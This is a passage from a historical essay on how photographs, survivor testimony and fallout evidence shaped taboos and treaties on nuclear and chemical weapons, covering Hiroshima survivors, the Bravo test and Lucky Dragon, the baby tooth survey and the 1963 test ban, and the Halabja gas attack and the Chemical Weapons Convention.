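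*Life* published photographs by Matsushige and Yamahata on 29 September 1952. Mitchell writes that the magazine printed all five of Matsushige's pictures, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts two. Mitchell describes the feature as a brief break in a blackout that American media kept up for decades.

The photographs came too late to start the taboo, because Truman and the United Nations had set the bomb apart from other weapons years earlier. But the photographs could still have hardened the world opinion that worried Dulles in 1953.

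### Why the cloud became the standard picture

Pictures of the mushroom cloud reached the public before pictures of the victims. The American military released photographs of the explosions on 11 August 1945, and *Time* and *Life* printed them that month. *Life* placed a drawing of the raid before its photographs, which made the bombing look like an ordinary act of war, according to *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future*, an essay on nuclear imagery. In the 1950s and 1960s, weapons tests supplied magazines with hundreds of sharper pictures, many in colour, that showed no victims. Censors in occupied Japan held back pictures of Hiroshima but allowed photographs of the American tests at Bikini in 1946.

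The essay argues that the mushroom cloud encourages people to admire the bomb, because it hides the people dying underneath and its symmetry makes the explosion look like a work of art. Magazines also surrounded it with photographs of technicians and control rooms, which suggested that competent people were in charge. In *Un-Stereotyping Nuclear Weapons?*, a guide for journalists, Arnold and Krenčeyová (2024) complain that news pictures of nuclear weapons still show clouds and missiles but hardly any people. They think this makes the danger seem remote and leaves audiences feeling helpless. They say the cloud also looks like the end of the story, when the suffering of people on the ground is just beginning. They are wary even of the photographs from Hiroshima, because black-and-white pictures can make nuclear weapons look like a thing of the past.

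These interpretations of the pictures don't measure how viewers responded. The cloud has surely frightened many people too, and the essay associates it with school air-raid drills and the Doomsday Clock. But someone who fears the cloud is probably worried about being under the next one. That fear could support restraint without any sympathy for the people of Hiroshima, an explanation of non-use closer to Waltz's than to Tannenwald's.

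Censorship cannot fully explain why the victims remained out of public view. In 1995, long after censorship had ended, the Smithsonian Institution planned to include evidence of their suffering in an exhibition of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. The museum removed that material after a public controversy.

### From silence to organised testimony

Many survivors had their own reasons for keeping quiet. Within weeks, rumours spread that radiation sickness was contagious, and some farmers refused to give survivors food. Later, employers turned them down, and families objected to marriages because they feared the children would be disabled. Sumiteru Taniguchi, who was sixteen when the Nagasaki bomb burned him, wore long sleeves all year to hide his scars. The Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, an American research body, examined survivors but had orders not to treat them. Its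 doctors sometimes treated them anyway, but many survivors felt like research specimens.

Some people did record what had happened to them. Students in Hiroshima put together a mimeographed collection of accounts in August 1946 to mourn their classmates. In 1950 the city gathered 165 accounts and published 18, but the Korean War limited the book's distribution, according to the City of Hiroshima's *Path to Peace Memorial City*. That August the city also cancelled its annual peace ceremony because the occupation authorities asked it to.

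Survivors found a much larger audience after March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Some survivors spoke at a world conference against nuclear weapons in Nagasaki in August 1956, and that month survivors founded the organisation Nihon Hidankyo. In their founding declaration, they promised "to save humanity from its crisis" while also saving themselves. The organisation campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons and for compensation from the Japanese government. A 1957 law gave medical benefits to some survivors, who had to prove where they had been when the bomb fell.

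The sequence complicates the Nobel Committee's account, in which testimony built the movement. Survivors had been writing for a decade before anger over a new weapons test gave them a national platform. Testimony and protest probably strengthened each other after that.

Americans met some survivors in person in 1955. Kiyoshi Tanimoto, a Methodist minister and one of Hersey's six subjects, helped bring 25 badly scarred young women to New York for surgery. The State Department objected, fearing the operations would look like an admission of guilt. Surgeons operated 138 times over 18 months. Tanimoto and two of the women also appeared on the television programme *This Is Your Life*.

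Taniguchi eventually went on speaking tours. He said he owed it to the people who had wanted to say the same things but had died first. Nihon Hidankyo sent members to the first United Nations special session on disarmament in 1978. At the second, in 1982, Hidankyo co-chair Senji Yamaguchi became the first survivor to speak from the podium of the General Assembly hall, according to *A Time for Diligence* (2024). He held up a photograph of the scars on his face and neck. The organisation returned with an exhibition in 2005, during a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

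Most survivor testimony reached the public well after Eisenhower and Dulles had failed to get nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons. Regular talks to school groups at Hiroshima's museum began in 1969, and the city's foundation started filming testimony in 1986. The number of published survivor accounts peaked in 1995, at more than 300.

### Survivors left out

Many of the victims were Korean. Japan ruled Korea until 1945 and had brought Koreans to work in its cities, some as conscripts. An estimated 20,000 Koreans died in Hiroshima, roughly one in seven of the dead, and an estimated 2,000 died in Nagasaki. For many years Korean survivors struggled to get official recognition and medical benefits.

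Korean survivors, who were victims of both the American bomb and Japanese rule, also fit badly into the story that many Japanese told about the war. The National Museum describes a "victim consciousness" in postwar Japan that focused on the atomic bombings and gave little attention to what Japanese forces had done in China and the Philippines. Leaving out Korean survivors made it easier for audiences in countries that Japan had occupied to dismiss testimony about Hiroshima as self-pity.

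Some people who say the Nagasaki bomb exposed them to radiation are still asking Japan to recognize them as survivors. In August 2026 Chiyoko Iwanaga, aged 90, asked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to grant them that status, Adnkronos' *PM Takaichi Urged to Recognize More Hibakusha* (2026) reports. Iwanaga pointed to 84 people who had won recognition after a lawsuit over the radioactive "black rain" that fell near Hiroshima, but Takaichi did not reply.

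### American opinion since 1945

Americans now approve of the bombings much less than they did in 1945. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) compares its own surveys with older ones by Gallup. It reports 85 percent approval in 1945, while some histories give 86 percent.

| Year | Approved or called the bombings justified | Called them not justified | How the pollster asked |
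|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 85% | – | Gallup, face to face |
| 1990 | 53% | – | Gallup, by phone |
| 1991–2005 | 53–59% in four polls | – | Gallup, by phone |
| 2015 | 56% | 34% | Pew, by phone |
| 2025 | 35% | 31% | Pew, online or by phone, with a "not sure" option |

Pew's polling series is too sparse to establish whether the photographs and the survivors reduced American approval of the bombings. It has no poll between 1945 and 1990, so the 32-point fall could have come at any time in those 45 years. In that time Japan became an ally, the Vietnam War made many Americans more sceptical of their government, and the generation that had fought Japan grew old. Approval then barely moved from 1990 to 2015, although survivors were speaking and publishing more than ever.

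The latest drop in the share calling the bombings justified is partly due to a change in the question. In 2025 Pew offered "not sure" as an answer for the first time, and a third of respondents chose it. The share calling the bombings unjustified did not rise; it was 34 percent in 2015 and 31 percent in 2025. Some people who would once have said "justified" when pressed by an interviewer probably now say they aren't sure.

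Differences within the 2025 survey also suggest that exposure to images explains only a small part of people's views on the bombings. Fifty-one percent of men but only 20 percent of women called the bombings justified, though both groups have presumably seen much the same photographs. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to call the bombings justified, and 48 percent of people over 64 did so, compared with 27 percent of those under 30.

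Whether people think the 1945 bombings were justified is a poor measure of the taboo, because someone can think Truman was right and still be horrified at the idea of a president using nuclear weapons again. Only 10 percent of Pew's respondents thought the development of nuclear weapons had made the world safer, so at least a quarter of the sample must have called the bombings justified without holding that view.

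### Replacing the witnesses

Japan had 91,105 officially certified survivors at the end of March 2026, 8,025 fewer than a year earlier, according to *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*. The number peaked at 372,264 in 1981. The survivors' average age was 86.66, and many were small children in 1945. Far fewer can give talks. The Japan Times reported that in April 2025 only 29 survivors in Hiroshima were still willing and able to tell their stories in public.

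Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' national organisation, may not outlive them. Its affiliates in 13 of Japan's 47 prefectures have disbanded, and members plan to decide by the summer of 2027 whether to dissolve the national organisation or hand it over to their children and other supporters, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Aging atomic bomb survivors in Japan weigh the future of peace movement* (2026). Groups of survivors' children and grandchildren that work with it have 1,999 members. Survivors still travel for now, and in late November 2026 some were due to attend the review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to *Japan A-Bomb Survivors to Attend Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026).

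Since 2012, Hiroshima has been training successors who each learn a survivor's story and retell it in talks, which began in 2015. By April 2025 the city had about 240 successors, eight for every survivor still giving talks there. Interactive recordings are another substitute for live testimony. In a well-known version developed by the USC Shoah Foundation, an American archive of Holocaust testimony, a survivor answers hundreds of questions on camera, and software plays the answer that best matches a visitor's question.

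Both methods preserve the content of testimony. Successors can also answer unexpected questions, but they have no scars to show and no memories of the day. A recording keeps the survivor's face and voice but can answer only what the interviewers thought to ask. Hiroshima has found enough people to give the talks, according to its figures. To learn whether these talks work as well as survivors' own, researchers would have to assign some school classes to a survivor and others to a successor or a recording, then compare the students months later. They could do this only while some survivors are well enough to take part.

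## The Lucky Dragon, strontium-90 and the test ban

In 1954, a US hydrogen bomb test brought Japan's atomic bomb survivors a national audience and started an argument about radioactive fallout. Nine years later, that argument led to the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. The United States was not at war with the people the test injured, so any effect the evidence of harm had came in peacetime.

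### The Bravo test

Early on 1 March 1954, American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations. They called the test Bravo. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons) but got 15 megatons, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that the designers wrongly expected lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, to stay inert.

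In *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that this mistake, which people often blame for what happened next, mattered less than an error about where the debris would go. The designers had warned that 15 megatons was possible, and a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated the inhabited atolls nearby. The fireball sucked up ten million tons of pulverised coral, coated it with radioactive material and lifted it more than 100,000 feet. A hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had left very little measurable fallout, so the planners assumed that debris from such a height would come down slowly and do no harm. Instead, the heavier grains fell within hours from a cloud about a hundred miles wide. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had shifted, but Kunkle and Ristvet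 show that the wind forecast had been essentially correct.

About five hours after the explosion, radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Many people there thought it was snow and played in it or ate it, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, from Rongelap on 3 March and from Utirik, another atoll, on 4 March. They left about 400 more on Ailuk, where they expected a lifetime dose well above the limit for their own staff. Kunkle and Ristvet point out that two available ships could have carried everyone.

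American doctors treated the evacuees while studying them. The head of health at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wrote that "purely by luck, good or bad" the project had got unusually good results on humans. A Marshallese senator later claimed that the exposure had been a planned experiment. Kunkle and Ristvet find that officials did not set up the study until a week after the test, but islanders understandably felt like guinea pigs.

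On 20 April representatives of the Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations to have the tests stopped or, failing that, made safer. American officials drafted a reply that wrongly said the islanders had "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects". The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to a press account held by the National Security Archive. The United States paid Bravo's Marshallese victims nothing until the mid-1960s and kept testing in the islands until August 1958.

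### The fishing boat

The test became a world scandal because of a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru, or Lucky Dragon No. 5. It was about 85 miles east of the explosion with 23 men aboard, outside the zone the US Navy had told ships to avoid. The Navy had drawn that zone to keep out spies, not to protect anyone from fallout. Ash reached the boat about an hour and a half after the explosion. A later estimate put the crew's dose at 290 roentgens, more than 70 times the limit for American test staff.

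The boat reached its home port of Yaizu on 14 March. Two days later the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the men had "A-bomb disease", a phrase that immediately linked them to Hiroshima. *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* (Mizukawa and Shimotaka, 2025) quotes the diary of Ichiro Moritaki, a Hiroshima professor who had lost the sight in one eye after the 1945 bombing. He and his family were furious and sat by the radio late into the night.

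American officials made things worse. Strauss suggested to President Eisenhower's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship". The embassy in Tokyo asked whether the fishermen or their relatives had Communist connections, and American specialists refused to tell the men's doctors what the ash contained.

Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died on 23 September. Burr and Montford write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that radiation "certainly played a role" in his death. American doctors at the time blamed his treatment, which by early September had included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. He died of complications from a blood infection, and two-thirds of the crew caught hepatitis, which also points to the transfusions. But Kuboyama was in hospital only because of the ash, so the test led to his death even if the doctors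 were right about the immediate cause. The United States gave his widow about $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million for the losses from its tests.

### Tuna and signatures

Some of the boat's catch had already gone to market. From 17 March Japanese newspapers reported finds of radioactive tuna, and people stopped buying fish. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that the accident made people realise contamination could reach them "through our food, our water, and our air". Americans heard less about it. In July a food safety official told the State Department that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the department kept the news even from its embassy in Tokyo.

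Nishimoto (1995), in *History of Hiroshima*, traces the petition against the hydrogen bomb to people who sold fish, though a popular story credits housewives in Suginami, a district of Tokyo. In April about 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers, who had abruptly lost their customers, met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market and began collecting signatures and demanding compensation. One organiser, the Suginami fishmonger Kenichi Sugawara, had worked in the labour movement when it was still illegal. The women of Suginami then took up the petition, and they and their allies collected 265,000 signatures in about a month, equal to 68 percent of the district's population. The national total passed 20 million by the end of 1954 and reached 32.59 million in little more than a year, in a country of about 90 million people.

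The Japanese government also changed its position, though not by much. In April the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, said he would not ask the United States to stop testing. By October he was asking it to move the tests as far away as possible or, if it could not, to make them smaller. The fishing industry's losses probably influenced him as much as the signatures did.

Nishimoto (2013) notes in *My Life* that the petition did not mention help for the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Heiichi Fujii, a Hiroshima businessman whose father and sister had died in the bombing, recalled a member of the local committee objecting that survivors would "stir up a fuss". A world conference grew out of the petition and met in Hiroshima in August 1955, and Fujii and others got relief for survivors onto its agenda. About 5,000 people attended the conference and related events, according to *Documenting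 Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* (Mizukawa, 2025). Survivors of the bombings and Marshall Islanders spoke there, a year before Nihon Hidankyo was founded.

### Strontium-90

Bravo's ash injured people near the explosion. Hydrogen bombs also sent finer particles into the stratosphere, where they spread around the world before settling. Scientists worried most about the strontium-90 in these particles, a radioactive form of the metal strontium that forms when nuclear explosions split uranium or plutonium atoms.

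Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds some of it into bones and teeth in calcium's place. Strontium-90 settled on pasture, cows and goats ate the grass, and some of it passed into their milk. Children took in the most for their size because they drank milk while their skeletons were growing. Once in the bone, the strontium irradiated the surrounding bone and marrow, which can cause bone cancer and leukaemia. Half of any amount of strontium-90 decays in about 29 years, so about a fifth of what fell in 1963 still exists.

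The American government knew about the problem before Bravo. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies were already tracking strontium-90 in food and in human and animal skeletons, under the name Project Sunshine. The commission publicly denied that the tests were harming anyone's health. By 1959, scientists had found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

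### The baby tooth survey

In December 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, the Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Baby teeth form before birth and during infancy and start to fall out at about six, so each one preserves a record of the strontium the child took in years earlier. Collecting them after they fall out does the child no harm.

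Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey. According to Washington University in St. Louis, volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and parents posted each tooth with a card of information about the child. Each child got a metal pin in return that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The US Public Health Service, part of the same government that was testing the bombs, paid $197,454 for the first five years. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, technicians crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity with a Geiger counter. They shielded the counter with steel from a First World War battleship because steel that old contained no fallout.

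Families had sent in about 320,000 teeth by 1970, and the researchers never used about 100,000 of them, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. The best-known result is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign the test ban treaty in 1963.

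The fifty-fold rise cannot have persuaded Kennedy, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. He could have known only the early results, from 1961. By then the strontium-90 level had almost tripled since testing began, according to an encyclopedia article, *Baby Tooth Survey*. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that another physician, Eric Reiss, presented findings from the survey to the Senate in support of the treaty. The diplomats had already finished negotiating by then, and Burr and Montford do not mention the survey in their overview of the negotiations. The survey probably helped to win support for the treaty, but there is little sign that it caused the treaty.

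The survey showed that children had been exposed to strontium-90, but unlike a photograph of a burned child, it did not show that anyone had been harmed. The researchers did not follow the children to see who fell sick. In 2001 American government scientists tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Nobody can identify those people, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other. The strontium-90 was easier to trace. Almost none exists in nature, so finding it in a tooth proved that it came from the bombs.

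Parents were alarmed to learn of strontium-90 in their own children's teeth and the milk they drank at home, whether or not they felt anything for strangers. Fear for one's own family probably did far more to stop the tests than sympathy for victims. The Marshall Islanders, who had the worst injuries, petitioned the United Nations within two months of their exposure but waited years for compensation.

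### From protest to a moratorium

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, responded to Bravo by calling for a "standstill agreement" on tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected any pause, arguing that it would do lasting military damage for brief political benefit. Eisenhower was more tempted, and in May 1954 he told the National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians in a difficult position. But he was reluctant to overrule Strauss, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

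At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put Washington under great pressure to do the same. Around the same time, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that a halt would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon. That summer, experts from both sides concluded in Geneva that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, less than a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb, and most underground explosions above five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did. All three rushed through a last round of tests before talks opened on 31 October.

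Eisenhower wanted to halt testing because he worried about world opinion, a concern Dulles pressed on his colleagues that spring, and advice from Bethe and the Geneva experts made a halt seem safe. The records do not show whether he would have stopped testing if his scientists had told him the United States was behind.

The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later. He put off atmospheric tests until the following spring, and opposition to fallout may have caused that delay of about seven months. The two sides exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, although the public had known about radioactive milk for years.

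### Why 1963

Fear of fallout can't explain why the treaty came in 1963, because the same bargain had been available for four years. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban atmospheric tests and leave underground ones for later. The Soviet Union rejected that offer and similar ones in 1961 and 1962. Both governments said they wanted a complete ban but could not agree on how to police it. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. They first asked for about 20 inspections a year, then for 8 or 10, and Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

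Some of this quarrel rested on a mistake. In early 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both leaders more interested in a deal, but they still disagreed about inspections. Khrushchev became willing to leave underground tests out of the ban only in the late spring of 1963, after secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. Countries could detect atmospheric explosions from outside Soviet territory, so a ban on those alone needed no inspectors.

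Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China to stop before its first nuclear test. He feared a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers, and China worried him most. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, thought that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only country refusing to cooperate on such an emotional subject. A treaty could embarrass China only if people around the world already cared about nuclear tests, and fallout was the main reason they did. Public feeling was therefore useful even to leaders with other aims.

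It was also useful to Kennedy at home. In a television address on 26 July, after the negotiators had agreed on the text, he warned Americans about "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) connects this line with a briefing on the tooth survey, but its timing makes it better evidence of how he won support for the treaty than of why he wanted it. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty once he had met their conditions on continued testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

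### What the treaty restrained

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory.

After the treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. That spared people worldwide a great deal of fallout, and Alvarez and Mangano (2022) call the treaty the first global environmental agreement. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. Underground tests sometimes leaked. The Baneberry test in Nevada in December 1970 sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high, and the superpowers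 kept a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

The treaty did not limit the number of weapons, their size or the circumstances in which a country might use them. Burr and Montford think it helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine. Alvarez and Mangano, who admire the tooth survey, concede that the treaty did not slow the nuclear build-up.

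Evidence of harm therefore led governments to act without a war, but only to stop the harm that people could measure. Strontium-90 in milk was an argument against testing bombs in the open air, and governments could answer it by testing underground. It was a much weaker argument against owning bombs. The treaty may even have made the bombs easier to keep, since it removed the reason many parents had for thinking about them. Diplomats did not complete a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and Senate Republicans then blocked American ratification.

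## Halabja and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The test ban treaty of 1963 left countries free to own nuclear weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Less than five years earlier, Iraqi aircraft had gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, and photographs of the dead had gone around the world within days. The photographs alone don't explain the ban, because diplomats had started work on the convention years before the attack and the stigma on gas was much older still.

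### The attack

Halabja lies in north-eastern Iraq, a few miles from Iran. By March 1988 the two countries had been at war for more than seven years, and Kurdish guerrillas who opposed Saddam Hussein's government were fighting on Iran's side. By the night of 15 March, the guerrillas and Iranian troops had almost captured the town.

Human Rights Watch's *First Anfal* reconstructs the next day from survivors' accounts. Iraqi aircraft and artillery began with conventional explosives and incendiaries, which drove families into cellars and shelters. At about three in the afternoon, people there smelled something that many compared to sweet apples. They pressed wet cloths to their faces but eventually had to come out into streets full of bodies. The aircraft had flown low enough for people to read their Iraqi markings. Most of the gas seems to have fallen on the north of the town, well away from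 the military bases. It included mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and the nerve agent sarin, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*.

Nobody knows how many people died. Iran said more than 5,500. Many accounts still repeat a figure of 5,000, which began as a rough estimate by Iranian officers that nobody could check at the time, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *In the north, Iran wages propaganda as well as military battle*. A French medical team put the number at 2,000 to 3,000, SpaceWar reports. The Kurdish researcher Shorsh Resool later compiled a list of names and counted at least 3,200 dead. That is probably a minimum, because the town was full of displaced villagers who could easily be missing from such a list.

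### How the pictures got out

Iran, which held Halabja, wanted everyone to see the bodies, whereas American censors had kept most pictures of Hiroshima's victims from the public for years. Iran flew in foreign journalists by helicopter, and The Times of London ran a front-page report on 22 March, six days after the attack, according to Cultural Survival's *The Real Victims of the Iran-Iraq War*. British television footage also went around the world. Kaveh Golestan, an Iranian photographer who was among the first to arrive, compared the scene to a film stopped on one frame.

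The best-known photographs show a dead man lying in the street with an infant in his arms. In Rudaw's *Halabja*, the Turkish photographer Ramazan Öztürk describes taking one of them two days after the attack. He called it "Silent Witness". Other accounts credit a famous picture of a father and infant to an Iranian photographer, Mehdi Jamshidi. Öztürk thinks people responded to the father's attempt to shield the baby from the gas. About two decades later, he showed his photographs at the trial of Saddam Hussein's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had ordered the attack.

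Iran had military reasons for publicising the attack. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that Iranian officials hoped condemnation would stop Iraq from using gas on their soldiers, which would make it easier for Iran to invade. The photographs were accurate, but they were also propaganda, and Iran's part in distributing them gave governments that preferred not to act a reason to be suspicious. In 1945, American officers had similarly dismissed Wilfred Burchett's report from Hiroshima as Japanese propaganda.

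### Blaming Iran

The United States leaned towards Iraq in the war. On 23 March 1988 the State Department's spokesman, Charles Redman, denounced Iraq for a "particularly grave violation" of the ban on gas, but said there were "indications" that Iran might have fired chemical shells too. American officials later suggested that Iranian gas had killed most of the victims.

The case against Iran depended on cyanide. Doctors had seen blue cheeks and fingernails at Halabja and suspected a cyanide compound, and American intelligence analysts believed that Iran had shown interest in such weapons while Iraq had never used them. The Trench gives two better explanations. A heavy dose of sarin produces similar signs, and tabun, another nerve agent that Iraq had used since 1984, can give off hydrogen cyanide as it breaks down. There is also hardly any evidence that Iran had the stocks, training or equipment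 for an attack on this scale. Iraqi files that Kurds seized in 1991 leave little doubt that Iraq was responsible. In an April 1988 message, Iraqi military intelligence referred to a video of "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja".

Iraqi officials still used the American accusation to their advantage, according to the researcher Joost Hiltermann, whom DW interviewed, and Washington delayed action in the UN Security Council for weeks. The Council then condemned chemical warfare in Resolution 612 without blaming anyone, in a meeting that lasted barely five minutes. According to The Trench, the United States went on to expand its political and economic ties with Iraq until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

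Earlier gas attacks had received even less attention. Iraq had been using chemical weapons against Iranian troops since 1983, and UN experts had confirmed it. In June 1987 Iraqi mustard gas killed about 130 people in the Iranian town of Sardasht. Middle East Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* counts forty gas attacks on Kurdish targets between April 1987 and August 1988. Arms Control Law's *Thinking of Halabja Today* (2013) describes a visit to a hospital near Brussels a few weeks after the Halabja attack, where the visitor met a boy of about five from the town who was recovering from the gas. Most of the other gas victims in the hospital were farmers from the countryside around Halabja, and no helicopters had taken journalists there.

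Halabja differed from these attacks in both the number of civilians killed and the presence of cameras, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Neither stopped Iraq, whose aircraft gassed more Kurds within a week and again in August, after the ceasefire with Iran.

### From Halabja to the convention

Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a ban on chemical weapons since 1980, and the United States had submitted a full draft in 1984. Inspections were the main obstacle, as they had been in the talks on nuclear tests. In August 1987, seven months before Halabja, the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections of any site, with no right of refusal. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race influenced that decision much more than anything that had happened in Iraq.

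The attacks on the Kurds helped bring about the Paris conference of January 1989. In September 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz condemned Iraq's latest gas attacks, and later that month President Ronald Reagan asked the United Nations for a conference to strengthen the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement against using gas in war. Halabja had made the subject notorious, but the August attacks directly prompted the request. A bill to impose sanctions on Iraq passed the Senate that autumn but later failed. In Paris, delegates from 149 countries, including Iraq, condemned the use of chemical weapons, expressed concern about "recent violations" without naming Iraq, and called for a convention as soon as possible.

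In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush agreed that their countries would stop making chemical weapons and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each. The two countries owned nearly all the world's chemical weapons, so the agreement removed much of the military case against a general ban. It was one of the arms agreements that ended the Cold War, and we can explain it without Halabja.

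The Gulf War of 1991 made Iraqi gas a danger to Western soldiers, who had to fight expecting a gas attack, though Iraq did not launch one against them. By then American leaders were citing the gassing of the Kurds as proof of Saddam Hussein's character. They had seen the same photographs in 1988, when Iraq was a useful partner. In May 1991 Bush gave up two American demands that had held back talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention: the right to retaliate with gas and the right to keep a small stockpile until other countries had joined. Negotiators finished the text the next year, and 130 countries signed it in Paris within three days of its opening for signature.

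Halabja probably made the ban more urgent and harder to oppose in public. But the superpowers' change of policy better explains why a treaty discussed for more than a decade became possible around 1990. The convention's preamble refers to the Geneva Protocol and does not mention any attack.

### An older stigma

Several of the countries that condemned gas in Paris had killed far more civilians with ordinary bombs. The political scientist Richard Price traces the taboo against gas to a series of political accidents. He thinks the cruelty of gas cannot explain why people treat it differently from other weapons.

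Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, begin their account in 1899, when governments at the Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany and then its enemies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. After the war, the American and British chemical industries, which wanted tariffs, and military gas departments, which feared closure, campaigned together about the horrors of future gas attacks. They hoped to win support for more preparation for gas warfare, but they frightened people into demanding a ban, because opponents of gas were saying the same things.

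At a naval conference in Washington in 1922, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on using gas first, although his own experts had recommended treating gas like any other weapon. Delegates accepted the ban partly because they thought it repeated the Hague rule. The Washington treaty never came into force, but negotiators reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each agreement helped make the ban a tradition by citing an earlier one as its justification.

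In the 1920s people still disputed whether gas was especially cruel. During the Senate debate on the Protocol, David Reed of Pennsylvania said it was kinder to blind an enemy for an hour than to blow him up or stab him with a bayonet. For most of its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq denied using gas. It then pleaded self-defence while endorsing the general rule, rather than arguing as Reed had that gas was kinder than other weapons. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because "you are living on a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald connect this remark with a long habit of treating gas as something civilised countries do not use on one another. That habit strengthened the rule in Europe but weakened it elsewhere, as when Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and said that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

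If Price is right, imagined attacks on cities did more to create this taboo, and victims did less, than one might expect. But he may underrate the victims, because gas had injured around a million soldiers in the First World War, and the scare stories might not have persuaded people in countries without blinded and coughing veterans. Deterrence also helped prevent the use of gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, although it can't explain why the United States did not use gas on Japanese troops in caves and tunnels when Japan could hardly have retaliated in kind.

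The Halabja photographs strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons, but the existing taboo may have contributed just as much to the shock they caused. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price says that people never got used to images of gassed civilians as they did to images of bombed ones. By 1988 viewers already believed that gas was forbidden, so they saw the attack as a crime, whereas they might have seen the bombing of a town as part of war.

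### Stigma and the scale of harm

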